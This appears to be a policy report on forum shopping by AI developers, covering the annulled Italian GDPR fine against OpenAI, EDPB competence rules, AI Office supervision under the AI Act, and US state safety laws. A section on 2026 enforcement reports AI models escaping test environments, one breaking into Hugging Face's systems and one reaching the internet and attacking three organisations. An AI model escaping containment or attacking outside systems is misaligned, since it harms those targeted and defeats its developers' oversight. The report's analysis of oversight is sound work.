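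OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. The Court of Rome (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) first suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision on the first ground, that the Garante had no power to make it. It did not consider the other nine grounds, so it never ruled on whether OpenAI had broken the law. Each side paid its own legal costs because the questions were new.

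As of June, the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). There is no public sign that it has. Italian law normally allows six months from the day the court files its judgment, plus a pause in August, so the deadline has probably passed or soon will. For now, the ruling comes from a single first-instance judge, and courts in other countries do not have to follow it.

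### Changing authority in the middle of a case

The GDPR has no explicit rule on what happens to a pending case when a company opens, moves or closes its main EU office. In 2019 the French and Swedish authorities asked the European Data Protection Board when an authority's power over a case becomes fixed. They listed several possible moments, from the arrival of a complaint to the final decision.

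The EDPB's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019) allows a case to move to another authority until a final decision is made. If a company creates a genuine EU establishment before then, it gets a lead authority, which takes over every pending case. What the first authority has already done stays valid, and the lead authority can use the evidence already collected.

The Board had practical reasons for this. A final decision is easy to identify, so there is less risk that both authorities claim a case or that neither does. The new lead also has the company's office in its territory, which makes its decisions easier to enforce.

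But the rule gives companies a long time to move, more than an earlier cut-off would have. The median inquiry that led to a DPC technology fine took about three years, and a company could move at any point during it. The rule also covers moves between EU countries, so OpenAI could in principle leave Ireland during a DPC inquiry, and the case would pass to the regulator in its new country.

The Board wrote that its rule should avoid "forum shopping or forum 'hopping'". It therefore requires the company to prove that its move is real and lasting. The old authority normally keeps some influence, because the new lead authority must send it a draft decision.

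The Garante finished its case against OpenAI nine months too late. The Irish subsidiary would have made no difference if the Garante had finished within twelve weeks of receiving OpenAI's last written answers on 20 November 2023. That would have been very fast, though, since OpenAI was entitled to a written defence and a hearing.

### Nobody in the Italian case tested the Dublin office

Two days before the DPC recognised OpenAI Ireland, the EDPB's *Opinion 04/2024 on the notion of main establishment of a controller* (2024) clarified the test for a main establishment. The office that makes the decisions about users' data has to be in the EU. If people in San Francisco make them, the company has no main establishment and no lead authority. The company bears the burden of proof, and authorities that disagree about its claim can refer the dispute to the EDPB.

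The Board based this partly on the GDPR's drafting history. The European Commission's first draft would have let a company have a main establishment even if it took no such decisions in the EU, but lawmakers deleted that part.

The Board expressly left aside companies with only one establishment in the EU, and the Court of Rome classified OpenAI, whose Dublin office was tiny at the time, as one of these. If a company's only EU office doesn't have to take the decisions, a company with one small office in Dublin can get a lead authority more easily than a company with offices in three countries. Now that OpenAI also has offices in Paris and Munich, it would probably have to pass the stricter test.

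The Garante did not dispute that Ireland's DPC had been the lead authority since 15 February 2024, only that this affected earlier breaches. The court accepted the recognition of OpenAI's Dublin office without examining it. Noyb's Austrian complaint did challenge the office's status, but it also ended up with the DPC. The Board's safeguard against companies switching regulators depends on authorities checking whether an establishment is real, and here the DPC both recognised the establishment and gained the case.

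### Finished and continuing breaches

The Garante argued that a case moves to the new lead authority only if the breach is still going on. It borrowed the terms "continuing" and "continuous" from the European Court of Human Rights. A "continuing" breach is one act or omission that lasts for some time, such as leaving a misleading privacy notice on a website. A "continuous" breach is a series of similar acts, such as sending an unlawful marketing email every month. Missing the 72-hour deadline was neither, because the breach was complete once OpenAI had failed to notify the Garante by 23 March 2023.

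The Garante therefore split the case. It kept the breaches it considered finished before February 2024 and sent the DPC the files on those that continued. For example, it fined OpenAI for launching ChatGPT without first documenting a legal basis for training, but left the DPC to decide whether legitimate interests, the basis OpenAI later gave, was valid.

The dispute depended on how to read the word "mainly" in Opinion 8/2019, where the Board wrote that the questions before it "mainly relate to infringements of a continuing or continuous nature". The Garante took this to limit the rule to such breaches. The court replied that "mainly" does not mean "only", and read the Board as just describing the cases in which a change of establishment is most likely to come up.

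The court also found the Garante's test impractical. A judge has to settle which authority can act before examining what the company did, but the test would require the judge to study each breach first. Lawyers could argue at length over whether a breach had ended, and two authorities could end up with parts of the same case, as happened here. The Garante had also argued that the law in force at the time of an act governs it. The court answered that the law had not changed, only the facts about OpenAI's offices.

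The practical objection is weaker for breaches that don't need a long inquiry, such as a missed 72-hour deadline. The rest of the Board's sentence also helps the Garante. The Board explained that a breach has to last "over a certain period of time" for the establishment to change, which suggests it was thinking of breaches that began before the change and continued after it.

The Board's taskforce on ChatGPT used similar terms in May 2024. In a footnote to its report, quoted by the Cross-Border Data Forum, it wrote that pending proceedings on continuing or continuous breaches should go to the new lead authority. The footnote leaves open what should happen to proceedings on other breaches.

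### Can any authority still punish the launch?

Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga think the ruling may have left nobody in charge. Their argument in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) goes like this:

1. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT it had no EU establishment, so each national authority could act for its own residents.
2. On the court's reasoning, they all lost that power when the DPC recognised OpenAI Ireland.
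3. The DPC leads only because OpenAI is established in Ireland, and OpenAI was not established there at the time of the launch.
4. The DPC may therefore have no power over breaches that had ended before February 2024.

The failure to report the data breach is the clearest example, since the deadline passed the day before the Irish company was formed. Christakis and Monga consider the law unsettled and suggest that the EU's Court of Justice should decide the question.

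The law firm ADVANT Nctm reads the ruling differently. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), it expects the DPC to take up the accusations and writes that the file "merely changes hands". Opinion 8/2019 partly supports this. The Board specifically considered companies that had no EU establishment when a case began, and wrote that the case would continue under the new lead authority. It would be odd to transfer a case to an authority that could not consider anything from before it took over. The GDPR also ties the lead authority's power to where the establishment is, and does not require the breach to have happened after the establishment opened.

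So a complete gap in enforcement seems less likely than Christakis and Monga fear, though only the Court of Justice could rule it out. If the Board was thinking only of continuing breaches, it never considered whether a new lead authority can punish a breach that ended before that authority took over.

Even if the DPC has the power, it may not use it, because the conduct is more than three years old and OpenAI has replaced the models involved many times. If the DPC does not act, the outcome for OpenAI is the same as if the DPC had no power. ADVANT Nctm itself says that the Garante's procedural defeat amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits.

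OpenAI also told the Garante that ChatGPT began as a research preview, and that the GDPR applied only once people in the EU had discovered it and used it as a service. The Garante replied that the deciding factor was the company's intention to offer a service, which it inferred from a free, easy-to-use website open to the whole world. It also pointed out that OpenAI and its lawyers had started on GDPR paperwork by 11 January 2023. The court did not decide this question. If another court accepted OpenAI's argument, a developer could release a model in Europe without EU privacy law applying until the model became popular.

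The ruling still leaves other authorities some powers over a company whose lead authority is Irish. As the Tribunale di Roma noted, they can handle a case that affects only people in their own country or that the lead authority declines, and they keep their emergency powers. The Garante could probably still block ChatGPT temporarily in an urgent case. The 2023 block led OpenAI to change the product within weeks, while the fine took nineteen months and was overturned.

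### The files that other authorities sent to Ireland

Only the Italian authority went on to issue a decision. The court observed that other authorities had begun cases over the same conduct, then accepted that Ireland was in charge and sent it their files. The court took this as support for its reading of the law. The support is modest, because a busy authority has reason to hand over a difficult case whatever it thinks the law requires.

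At least one other country's authority may have been close to a decision on OpenAI. Writing for the Cross-Border Data Forum, Christakis recalls that an official there told him on a call shortly after the Italian fine that the decision was ready and would appear imminently. It had not appeared by March 2026.

One complaint that went from the Netherlands to Ireland is publicly documented. In June 2023 a user asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data about them that it had used for training, its legal grounds for using it, and the names of the third parties it had got the data from or shared it with. The user was unhappy with the answer and complained in October to the Dutch authority, which passed the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) on 2 April 2024. The DPC wrote to OpenAI almost six months later, according to its *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose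 of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025).

OpenAI then sent the user a copy of the personal data it held and some information about training. The user replied the next day that they were still dissatisfied and raised their right to object to the use of their data for training. OpenAI answered that its training data is not indexed by person, so it could not find everything about one person. It had searched for the user's email address and found nothing. It promised to filter the user's verified personal data out of future training.

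The DPC asked the user to get in touch if this was not enough, and heard nothing. In May 2025, nineteen months after the original complaint, it recorded the case as amicably resolved.

The user got more than OpenAI had first offered. But the user's silence is weak evidence of satisfaction, particularly since they had objected to the previous answer within a day. The DPC also did not decide whether a company may train on personal data that it cannot find when people ask for it.

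However, the complaint is slight evidence against the enforcement gap. The user's request and complaint both dated from 2023, before the DPC had recognised OpenAI Ireland, and the DPC dealt with them anyway. But failing to answer a request properly is arguably a continuing breach, so this does not show that the DPC could punish a breach that had ended.

### DeepSeek and Clearview AI stay outside

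DeepSeek is still in the position OpenAI was in before February 2024. About a dozen European authorities are investigating it in parallel. Christakis and Monga imagine DeepSeek opening an office and having that office recognised a month before one of those authorities issues a fine. On the Court of Rome's reasoning, the fine would be annulled, and all the other pending cases would go to the country DeepSeek had chosen. Italy's ban on the app might survive, since the Board considers that what an authority did before the change stays valid.

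Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview AI €20 million, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million. Clearview does not appear to have paid any of the total, which is more than €90 million. The company says it has no offices or customers in the EU, which leaves the authorities with little to seize or block. Several supervisors that cannot enforce their decisions can therefore be less of a threat to a company than one that can.

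Decisions were easier to enforce against OpenAI than against Clearview because OpenAI wanted to keep its European users. It had no EU establishment in April 2023, but it changed ChatGPT to get back into Italy, and in 2025 it provided a guarantee for the whole €15 million. This weakens the argument that only the authority where a company has its office can enforce decisions against it. Any large country can put pressure on a developer that wants to do business there, and Clearview is a poor guide to how such a developer would behave.

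### What the dates say about OpenAI's motive

The case shows that a company can end a national proceeding by establishing itself in another EU country, at least before one Italian court. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI went to Ireland for that purpose, because the court made no finding on intent (PPC Land, 2026).

The dates mostly favour OpenAI. It incorporated the Irish company six days before the Garante's first order, so the order cannot have prompted the plan. The incorporation came four days after the bug, but OpenAI says it was already working on the subsidiary, and its report of the breach to the DPC fits that account. In late December 2023, about a month before the Garante made its formal accusations, OpenAI told its European users that the Irish company would take over in February.

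But by December the Garante had been investigating for nine months and had sent a second round of questions. Authorities in several other countries had opened cases too. OpenAI told the Garante that it had fewer than 400 employees in early 2023 and had to answer many data protection authorities within a very short time. Its lawyers very likely noticed that an Irish establishment would reduce the number of authorities it had to answer to one.

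If thirty authorities had each fined OpenAI €15 million, the total would have been €450 million, so having a lead authority was worth a great deal to the company. But moving to Paris would also have ended the Italian case, so the case is weak evidence of why OpenAI chose Ireland.

The next developer's move will be easier to interpret because later developers can read the judgment, whereas OpenAI acted before any court had applied the Board's rule to an AI company. ADVANT Nctm already describes the choice of country, and how quickly a company gets recognition there, as "a strategic lever for risk management". If a developer with a dozen open cases set up in a country where it had no staff and no other business reason to be, that would be far better evidence of forum shopping than anything in OpenAI's timeline.

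## Can a developer choose its supervisor under the EU AI Act?

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission supervises all general-purpose models through its AI Office, wherever the developer has its headquarters. The Act has no lead national authority for these models, so OpenAI's Dublin office does not affect who supervises its models under the Act, although it gave OpenAI a lead data protection authority and ended the Italian case. A developer can still keep a model out of the EU or use it only inside the company, and those choices matter much more than where it opens an office.

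### One supervisor for every general-purpose model

The Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even one with no establishment there, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the chapter on these models (SpringLex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*). The Commission therefore supervises Mistral in Paris, OpenAI with its Dublin subsidiary and DeepSeek with no EU office, and it would still supervise Mistral if the company moved to Malta.

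The official reason for central supervision is expertise, not concern about forum shopping. *Recital 162*, in the Act's preamble, describes central supervision as the best use of "centralised Union expertise".

Every developer has to document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Those whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, must also test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to belong in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a guide to the Act, sets out what the Commission has been able to do since 2 August 2026:

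- demand documents and other information
- test a model, or have outside experts test it, and require the developer to give access
- require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw the model
- fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher

Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line.

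### Why the representative's country makes little difference

A developer based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years, gives the AI Office information and cooperates with it. According to the Future of Life Institute, the representative must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office if the developer breaks the rules. Developers of free and open-source models don't need a representative unless the models pose systemic risk.

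A developer can pick a representative in any EU country, but the representative deals with the same AI Office wherever it is based.

A company's location has some minor effects when the AI Office supervises a finished product such as a chatbot. The AI Office sends copies of its information requests to the authority in the country where the company or its representative is based, and tells that authority before it inspects the company. In some countries, a judge has to approve the inspection. The judge can check that it is not arbitrary or excessive, but cannot question whether the investigation is necessary or demand the AI Office's file. A company could therefore choose a country whose judges might delay an inspection, but it would gain little.

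Inspectors can enter premises only in the EU. Most of what they would want to see at OpenAI or Anthropic is in San Francisco, so they will depend mainly on written answers and remote access to the models.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The AI Act distinguishes general-purpose models, such as the GPT models, from the AI systems that companies build on them, such as ChatGPT. National authorities enforce most of the rules on systems, so a developer could have had one supervisor for its model and several others for its chatbot.

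The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) mostly closed this gap. From 2 August 2026, it made the AI Office the only supervisor under the Act for two kinds of system:

- systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's own developer, or by another company in the same group
- systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, or are one themselves

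The Commission's November 2025 proposal covered cases where the system and model came from the same provider, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026). OpenAI's Irish subsidiary provides ChatGPT in Europe, while the American company develops the models. Under that wording, OpenAI could have argued that these were two different providers and that national authorities should supervise ChatGPT. The final text rules out this argument by including company groups.

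The amendments leave national authorities to supervise some of a developer's own systems: those in regulated products such as medical devices, those that help run critical infrastructure, those for the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police forces, border agencies and financial institutions. They do so because specialised supervisors already cover many of these fields. For example, if OpenAI built a system to balance a national power grid, the AI Office would supervise the underlying model, but national authorities would supervise the system.

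| Product | Supervisor under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model on the EU market | AI Office |
| A chatbot made by the model's developer or its group | AI Office |
| AI built into a very large platform or search engine | AI Office |
| A recruitment tool that an unrelated company builds on the model | National authorities |
| The developer's own system for running a power grid | National authorities |
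| A model still in research and not yet on the market | Disputed, possibly none |

The AI Office can make a company's commitments legally binding and reopen the case if the company breaks them. It must publish these decisions with the company's name, whereas the Irish DPC announced the December commitments on private messages without naming anyone. The AI Office can also fine a company that refuses to cooperate up to 5% of its average daily revenue for each day of delay.

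For now, the AI Office has less to enforce against systems than against models. The amendments postponed the rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Until then, the Office's enforcement against systems mainly covers the bans on certain harmful practices and the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI.

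### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

At the end of August 2026, ChatGPT came under the stricter tier of the Digital Services Act, along with Reddit and Roblox (The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026)). This tier is for services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Smaller services answer to the regulator in the country where the company has its main establishment, so a company that chooses Dublin also chooses Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Once the Commission designates a service as very large, only the Commission can enforce the extra duties, which include assessing the service's risks to society and paying for yearly independent audits. It can also take over cases about the ordinary duties.

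Because ChatGPT has passed the threshold, OpenAI could not change who enforces the extra duties by moving its subsidiary from Dublin to Luxembourg. A smaller rival can still choose its home regulator until it grows past the threshold.

The designation changes less under the AI Act, because the AI Office was already responsible for supervising ChatGPT, whose model and system were built by the same group. Designation matters more for companies that use someone else's model. If Reddit added a search assistant built on an outside developer's model, the AI Office would supervise the assistant because Reddit is a very large platform.

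Although both laws are enforced in Brussels, the Commission can use information gathered under one to enforce the other only if the company agrees, according to the preamble to the 2026 amendments. OpenAI could give the Commission a document about ChatGPT's risks under the Digital Services Act and then refuse to let the AI Office use it. The DPC also remains the lead authority for ChatGPT's use of personal data.

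### Partners, sandboxes and certifiers

A developer can affect who supervises a product by deciding who builds it. If Anthropic builds a recruitment tool from Claude, the AI Office supervises the tool, but if Anthropic sells access to Claude and an unrelated company in Madrid builds it, national authorities supervise it. Each national authority can act on systems sold in its own country, so the second arrangement does not give the tool one lenient supervisor for all of Europe.

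Some of those authorities may not be ready. Marcelin writes that governments had to name theirs by August 2025, but by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries. An unprepared authority is lenient in practice, although a company benefits only on its sales in that country.

Each EU country must have at least one regulatory sandbox for AI (a supervised test scheme), alone or jointly with others, by August 2027. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act for what happens in the sandbox. Other EU countries must recognise the company's participation, so a lenient sandbox could work a little like a financial passport.

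Frontier developers have little of this choice for their own chatbots and agents. The national sandboxes are for systems under national supervision. The AI Office may set up an EU sandbox for the systems it supervises, but small and medium-sized companies would have priority in it, so OpenAI might have to wait for a place.

Companies have a similar choice over certification. Some high-risk systems need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before they go on sale. The company can normally choose any notified body in the EU and pays its fees, which gives notified bodies the same incentive to be lenient that credit rating agencies have. But for systems under the AI Office, the company applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body. The company still pays the notified body directly, but can't switch to another if it dislikes the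 first one's standards.

Developers currently have few certifiers to choose from. Perugini writes in *Europe's regulatory double bind* that most candidates have not yet been officially designated for AI Act work. Most chatbots don't need certification anyway.

### Keeping a model out of the EU

The Act applies to models on the EU market, so a developer can avoid it by not offering a model there. In 2024, Meta denied European companies and developers access to its new Llama models that could interpret images because, it said, European regulation was unpredictable. Its main complaint was about data protection law, so the case shows that developers will withhold models from Europe, but not that the AI Act makes them do it.

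The threat of a fine is a weak reason for a developer to stay out of the EU market. For a hypothetical developer that earns 20% of its revenue in the EU, the maximum fine of 3% of worldwide revenue would equal about eight weeks of EU sales. Staying out for a year would cost it more than six times as much in lost sales. A short delay is more tempting, particularly if the developer has not finished its safety tests or wants to see how the AI Office treats a competitor.

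Withholding a model from the EU may not keep its developer outside the Act if other companies build products on the model. For example, a developer might release a model only in the United States, and another company might build it into an app sold in France. The Future of Life Institute argues, though no court has confirmed, that the developer could still have duties under the Act, because the preamble says the model rules should also apply when a model is part of a system.

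Withholding a model from the EU does not protect Europeans from people who misuse it elsewhere, and the AI Office has less power to demand information about a withheld model.

### Models used only inside the company

A developer can also train a model without releasing it anywhere. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market, according to SpringLex's *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models*.

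This exemption does not cover every internal use of a model. If a developer secretly used a new model to answer its customers' questions, the model would be helping to provide a service, so it would probably fall under the Act. A model that works for months on designing its successor is a harder case, because that work is research in the ordinary sense but could also be the most dangerous thing the company does.

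The preamble is not much help. In the text published by the Future of Life Institute, it states that models with systemic risk should "always be subject" to the relevant duties, but then states that the definition should not cover models used before they reach the market.

Internal use could therefore be the easiest way to avoid supervision. The company only has to delay sales, and it can use the model in the meantime. It doesn't have to open an office, move staff or give up the European market for good.

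### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

This became a real dispute in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler is a founder of Prighter, which represents DeepSeek in the EU. The requests went to leading developers and covered security, safety and copyright (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

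Euronews first reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic in October how they contain and test their models. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any EU-based organisations.

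Some lawyers say the Act does not cover these incidents, because both happened during testing. If the models were still in research, they did not yet count as general-purpose models, so the duty to assess and reduce their risks had not begun.

The Commission has several possible answers. The Act requires developers to address systemic risks that come from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the computing threshold, which can happen well before release. Both rules would be odd if the Act did not apply to anything before release. The exemption covers only models that have not reached the market, so it should not protect a test of a model that customers could already use. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act. That makes it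 a little harder for the company to argue that the Act did not apply, although a cautious company might report an incident without accepting that it had to.

The lawyers' argument is still serious. The duties fall on the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and a model outside the definition has no such provider. A court would have to decide whether the word "development" extends the duties back to the research stage or only requires a developer to consider at launch what went wrong earlier.

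Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that Bloomberg's sources said formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The sources said the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

These cases matter more for choosing a supervisor than which country a company chooses. If the Commission wins, a developer that wants to sell in Europe will have to accept some supervision of how it builds its models. If the Commission loses, the AI Office's full powers will begin only when a model is released, and the developer can choose the release date.

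### Does the AI Office have enough people?

The AI Office had more than 140 staff before its powers took effect, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). If the safety unit worked only on the eight developers whose European arrangements are known, it would have about five people for each. The DPC has about twice as many staff as the whole AI Office, but it covers every industry.

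The AI Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 outside experts, most of them academics. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission. Few national authorities could assemble such a group. But its members have other jobs, and five officials per developer is not many when each developer releases several models a year.

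The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office a lot more work by adding chatbots, agents and the AI on the largest platforms to its remit. They also require it to have "adequate resources", but don't set a budget. The Office can recover the cost of an investigation from a company that has broken the rules. Unlike American bank supervisors, it has no rival that the company could switch to and pay instead.

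A central supervisor can develop the same habits as a national one. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, from the European Commission, describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". These dialogues resemble the DPC's supervision before launch, and their results are just as hard for outsiders to judge.

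Most of the relevant developers have signed a voluntary code of practice, and the Commission has said it will mainly check whether signatories follow the code. The Future of Life Institute thinks this makes complaints and warnings from others more important.

### A supervisor inside the Commission

Unlike national data protection authorities, the AI Office has no guarantee of independence. The European Central Bank also has such a guarantee, in the EU treaties. Legally, the AI Office is a "function" of the European Commission. The Commission's members are politicians, and it also negotiates trade and promotes European industry. The AI Office helps European AI companies find customers, so it has the same mix of roles as Ireland's new national AI office.

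Trade is the most obvious source of pressure. On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology companies. The next day President Trump announced a Section 301 investigation, the procedure the United States used to impose tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018. Perugini argues that the EU is now harmed whether it enforces its digital rules or retreats from them.

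This changes the argument about the host state's incentives. The Commission answers for the whole EU, so it has no reason to ignore harm in France or Poland, as a purely self-interested Irish authority might. But it also has more to lose, because a trade dispute can hit exporters in every industry, while Ireland risks jobs in only one. The EU sells roughly €500 billion of goods a year to the United States, so a tariff increase of one percentage point on those goods would add about €5 billion a year in duties. By comparison, the maximum AI Act fine on a developer with €20 billion in revenue is €600 million. The Commission might well overlook a small breach if it feared tariffs.

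So far the evidence that pressure has made the AI Office lenient is weak. The high-risk rules were postponed after large technology companies lobbied for it, but the technical standards were also late, and Perugini accepts that public sources cannot show which mattered more. The amendments did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. After Trump's threat, the AI Office sent developers its first requests for information, and the Commission put ChatGPT under stricter rules. But information requests carry little risk for the Commission. A large fine on OpenAI, or an order to withdraw one of its models, would be a much better test of the Commission's independence.

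### If the AI Office does nothing

For general-purpose models, the AI Act has nothing like the other authorities' right to object to an Irish draft decision. Other people can ask the AI Office to act, but they cannot act in its place:

- A national authority can ask it to use its powers. If the request concerns a chatbot or other system that the AI Office supervises, it must say within four months whether it will act, and give reasons if it won't.
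- The scientific panel can send a formal alert about a dangerous model if a majority of its members agree. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.
- Companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer.
- Employees can report violations through a confidential tool, and members of the public can complain about the systems that the AI Office supervises, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

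The deadlines improve on the GDPR, but the AI Office can meet all of them by explaining why it will not act. If the AI Office were lenient, all developers would benefit without having to move.

National authorities still have powers under other laws, such as the GDPR's emergency procedure. That procedure would not help against a model that could design a biological weapon, because the risk need not involve personal data. A government that thought the AI Office was neglecting such a risk could sue the Commission in the EU's courts for failing to act, but the case would probably take more than a year, and the courts usually let the Commission decide which investigations to open.

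## Can a developer choose its supervisor in the United States?

An American AI developer can choose which states it incorporates in and where its researchers work, but every state where it has users can still supervise it. The United States has nothing like the EU's one-stop shop, so any state's attorney general can sue on behalf of local residents. Developers could escape state supervision only if Congress overrode the states, and some developers have lobbied for that.

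### Where OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are incorporated

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware public benefit corporations with headquarters in San Francisco. Their directors must balance shareholders' profits against a public purpose written into each company's charter. Elon Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in 2023, but its main offices are in Palo Alto, California. SpaceX, a Texas corporation, bought xAI in February 2026.

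Anthropic and xAI could switch to another state's company law with a board decision and a shareholder vote. A public-benefit purpose is not much of an obstacle, since xAI dropped its own in 2024. But they would gain little, because the state of incorporation mainly affects shareholders, and the studies of Delaware and Nevada found mixed effects even on them. Anthropic's incorporation in Delaware, for example, does not give any state official the job of inspecting Claude.

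OpenAI is different because a charity controls it.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its assets must serve its charitable purpose, so state attorneys general police charities on the public's behalf. Delaware's attorney general had authority over OpenAI because it was incorporated there, and California's had authority because the charity worked and held assets in that state. When OpenAI decided to give its investors ordinary shares in the business, either attorney general could have gone to court to stop the change.

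They investigated for more than a year. OpenAI's first plan would have removed the nonprofit from overseeing the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI gave up that plan, and in October 2025 Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced that she had no objection to the new one. OpenAI had agreed to several conditions:

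- The nonprofit appoints and removes the directors of the for-profit company.
- On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a product.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors must not sit on the company's board.

California signed its own agreement, the Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which also keeps the nonprofit in control. Attorney General Rob Bonta then told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the restructuring in court.

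This formally gives OpenAI a check on its releases that no state requires Anthropic or xAI to accept, but the check depends on directors who may be reluctant to use it. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The condition about separate directors is also weak, since it would let six members of an eight-member nonprofit board sit on both boards.

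### Why OpenAI could not easily leave California

In September 2025, while the review was still open, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the restructuring. The company said it had no plans to leave.

Leaving California would not have solved OpenAI's problem. Moving the staff to Texas would have left the nonprofit incorporated in Delaware, so Jennings would have kept her authority. California could still have asked a court to protect the charitable assets that OpenAI had built there over ten years. Reincorporating the nonprofit elsewhere would have given the attorneys general another transaction to challenge. A move would also have taken time, and investors had made billions of dollars of funding conditional on the restructuring. Many researchers might have stayed in San Francisco and joined competitors.

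When the review ended, Bonta announced that OpenAI had committed to stay in California. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had told Bonta it would not threaten to leave if the state sued.

In March 2025, Delaware loosened its company law to keep firms that could leave after a shareholder vote. In October, its attorney general obtained safety conditions from a company that could not leave that way. The contrast fits the idea that authorities are firmer with companies that cannot easily leave, but it is only suggestive because different officials made the two decisions.

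### Which developers SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover

California and New York have each passed a safety law for frontier developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The main duties apply to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

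A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
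|---|---|---|
| Connecting factor | None stated | The model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

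The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines the developers it covers by computing power and revenue, and its definitions do not mention location. Read literally, the law would cover a developer in Shanghai with no Californian customers. But courts generally presume that a state legislature intends its laws to apply only within the state, and they can hear a case against a company only if it has some link to the state.

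The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains an explicit limit that may help it survive legal challenges, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The US Constitution restricts how far a state can regulate business elsewhere, but it leaves states a lot of room to regulate what companies sell within their borders. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states.

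### Would moving headquarters help?

If OpenAI moved its headquarters to Austin, New Yorkers would still use ChatGPT, so the RAISE Act would still apply. The text of SB 53 would also still cover OpenAI, and courts would probably enforce it, because OpenAI would still be offering its models to Californians. To avoid both laws, OpenAI would have to stop serving California and New York, which have about a sixth of the American population.

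The fines alone would not justify a move. A developer with $13 billion in yearly revenue, roughly what OpenAI earned in 2025, takes in $1 million about every 40 minutes. A company might still move if it expected California's next law to be much stricter, or if it wanted to avoid the state's taxes.

Moving could weaken protections for a company's whistleblowers. SB 53 protects employees responsible for handling the most serious safety risks if they report dangers to the authorities. These protections are part of California's Labor Code, so they may not cover a safety team that works in Texas. New York's law has no such protections.

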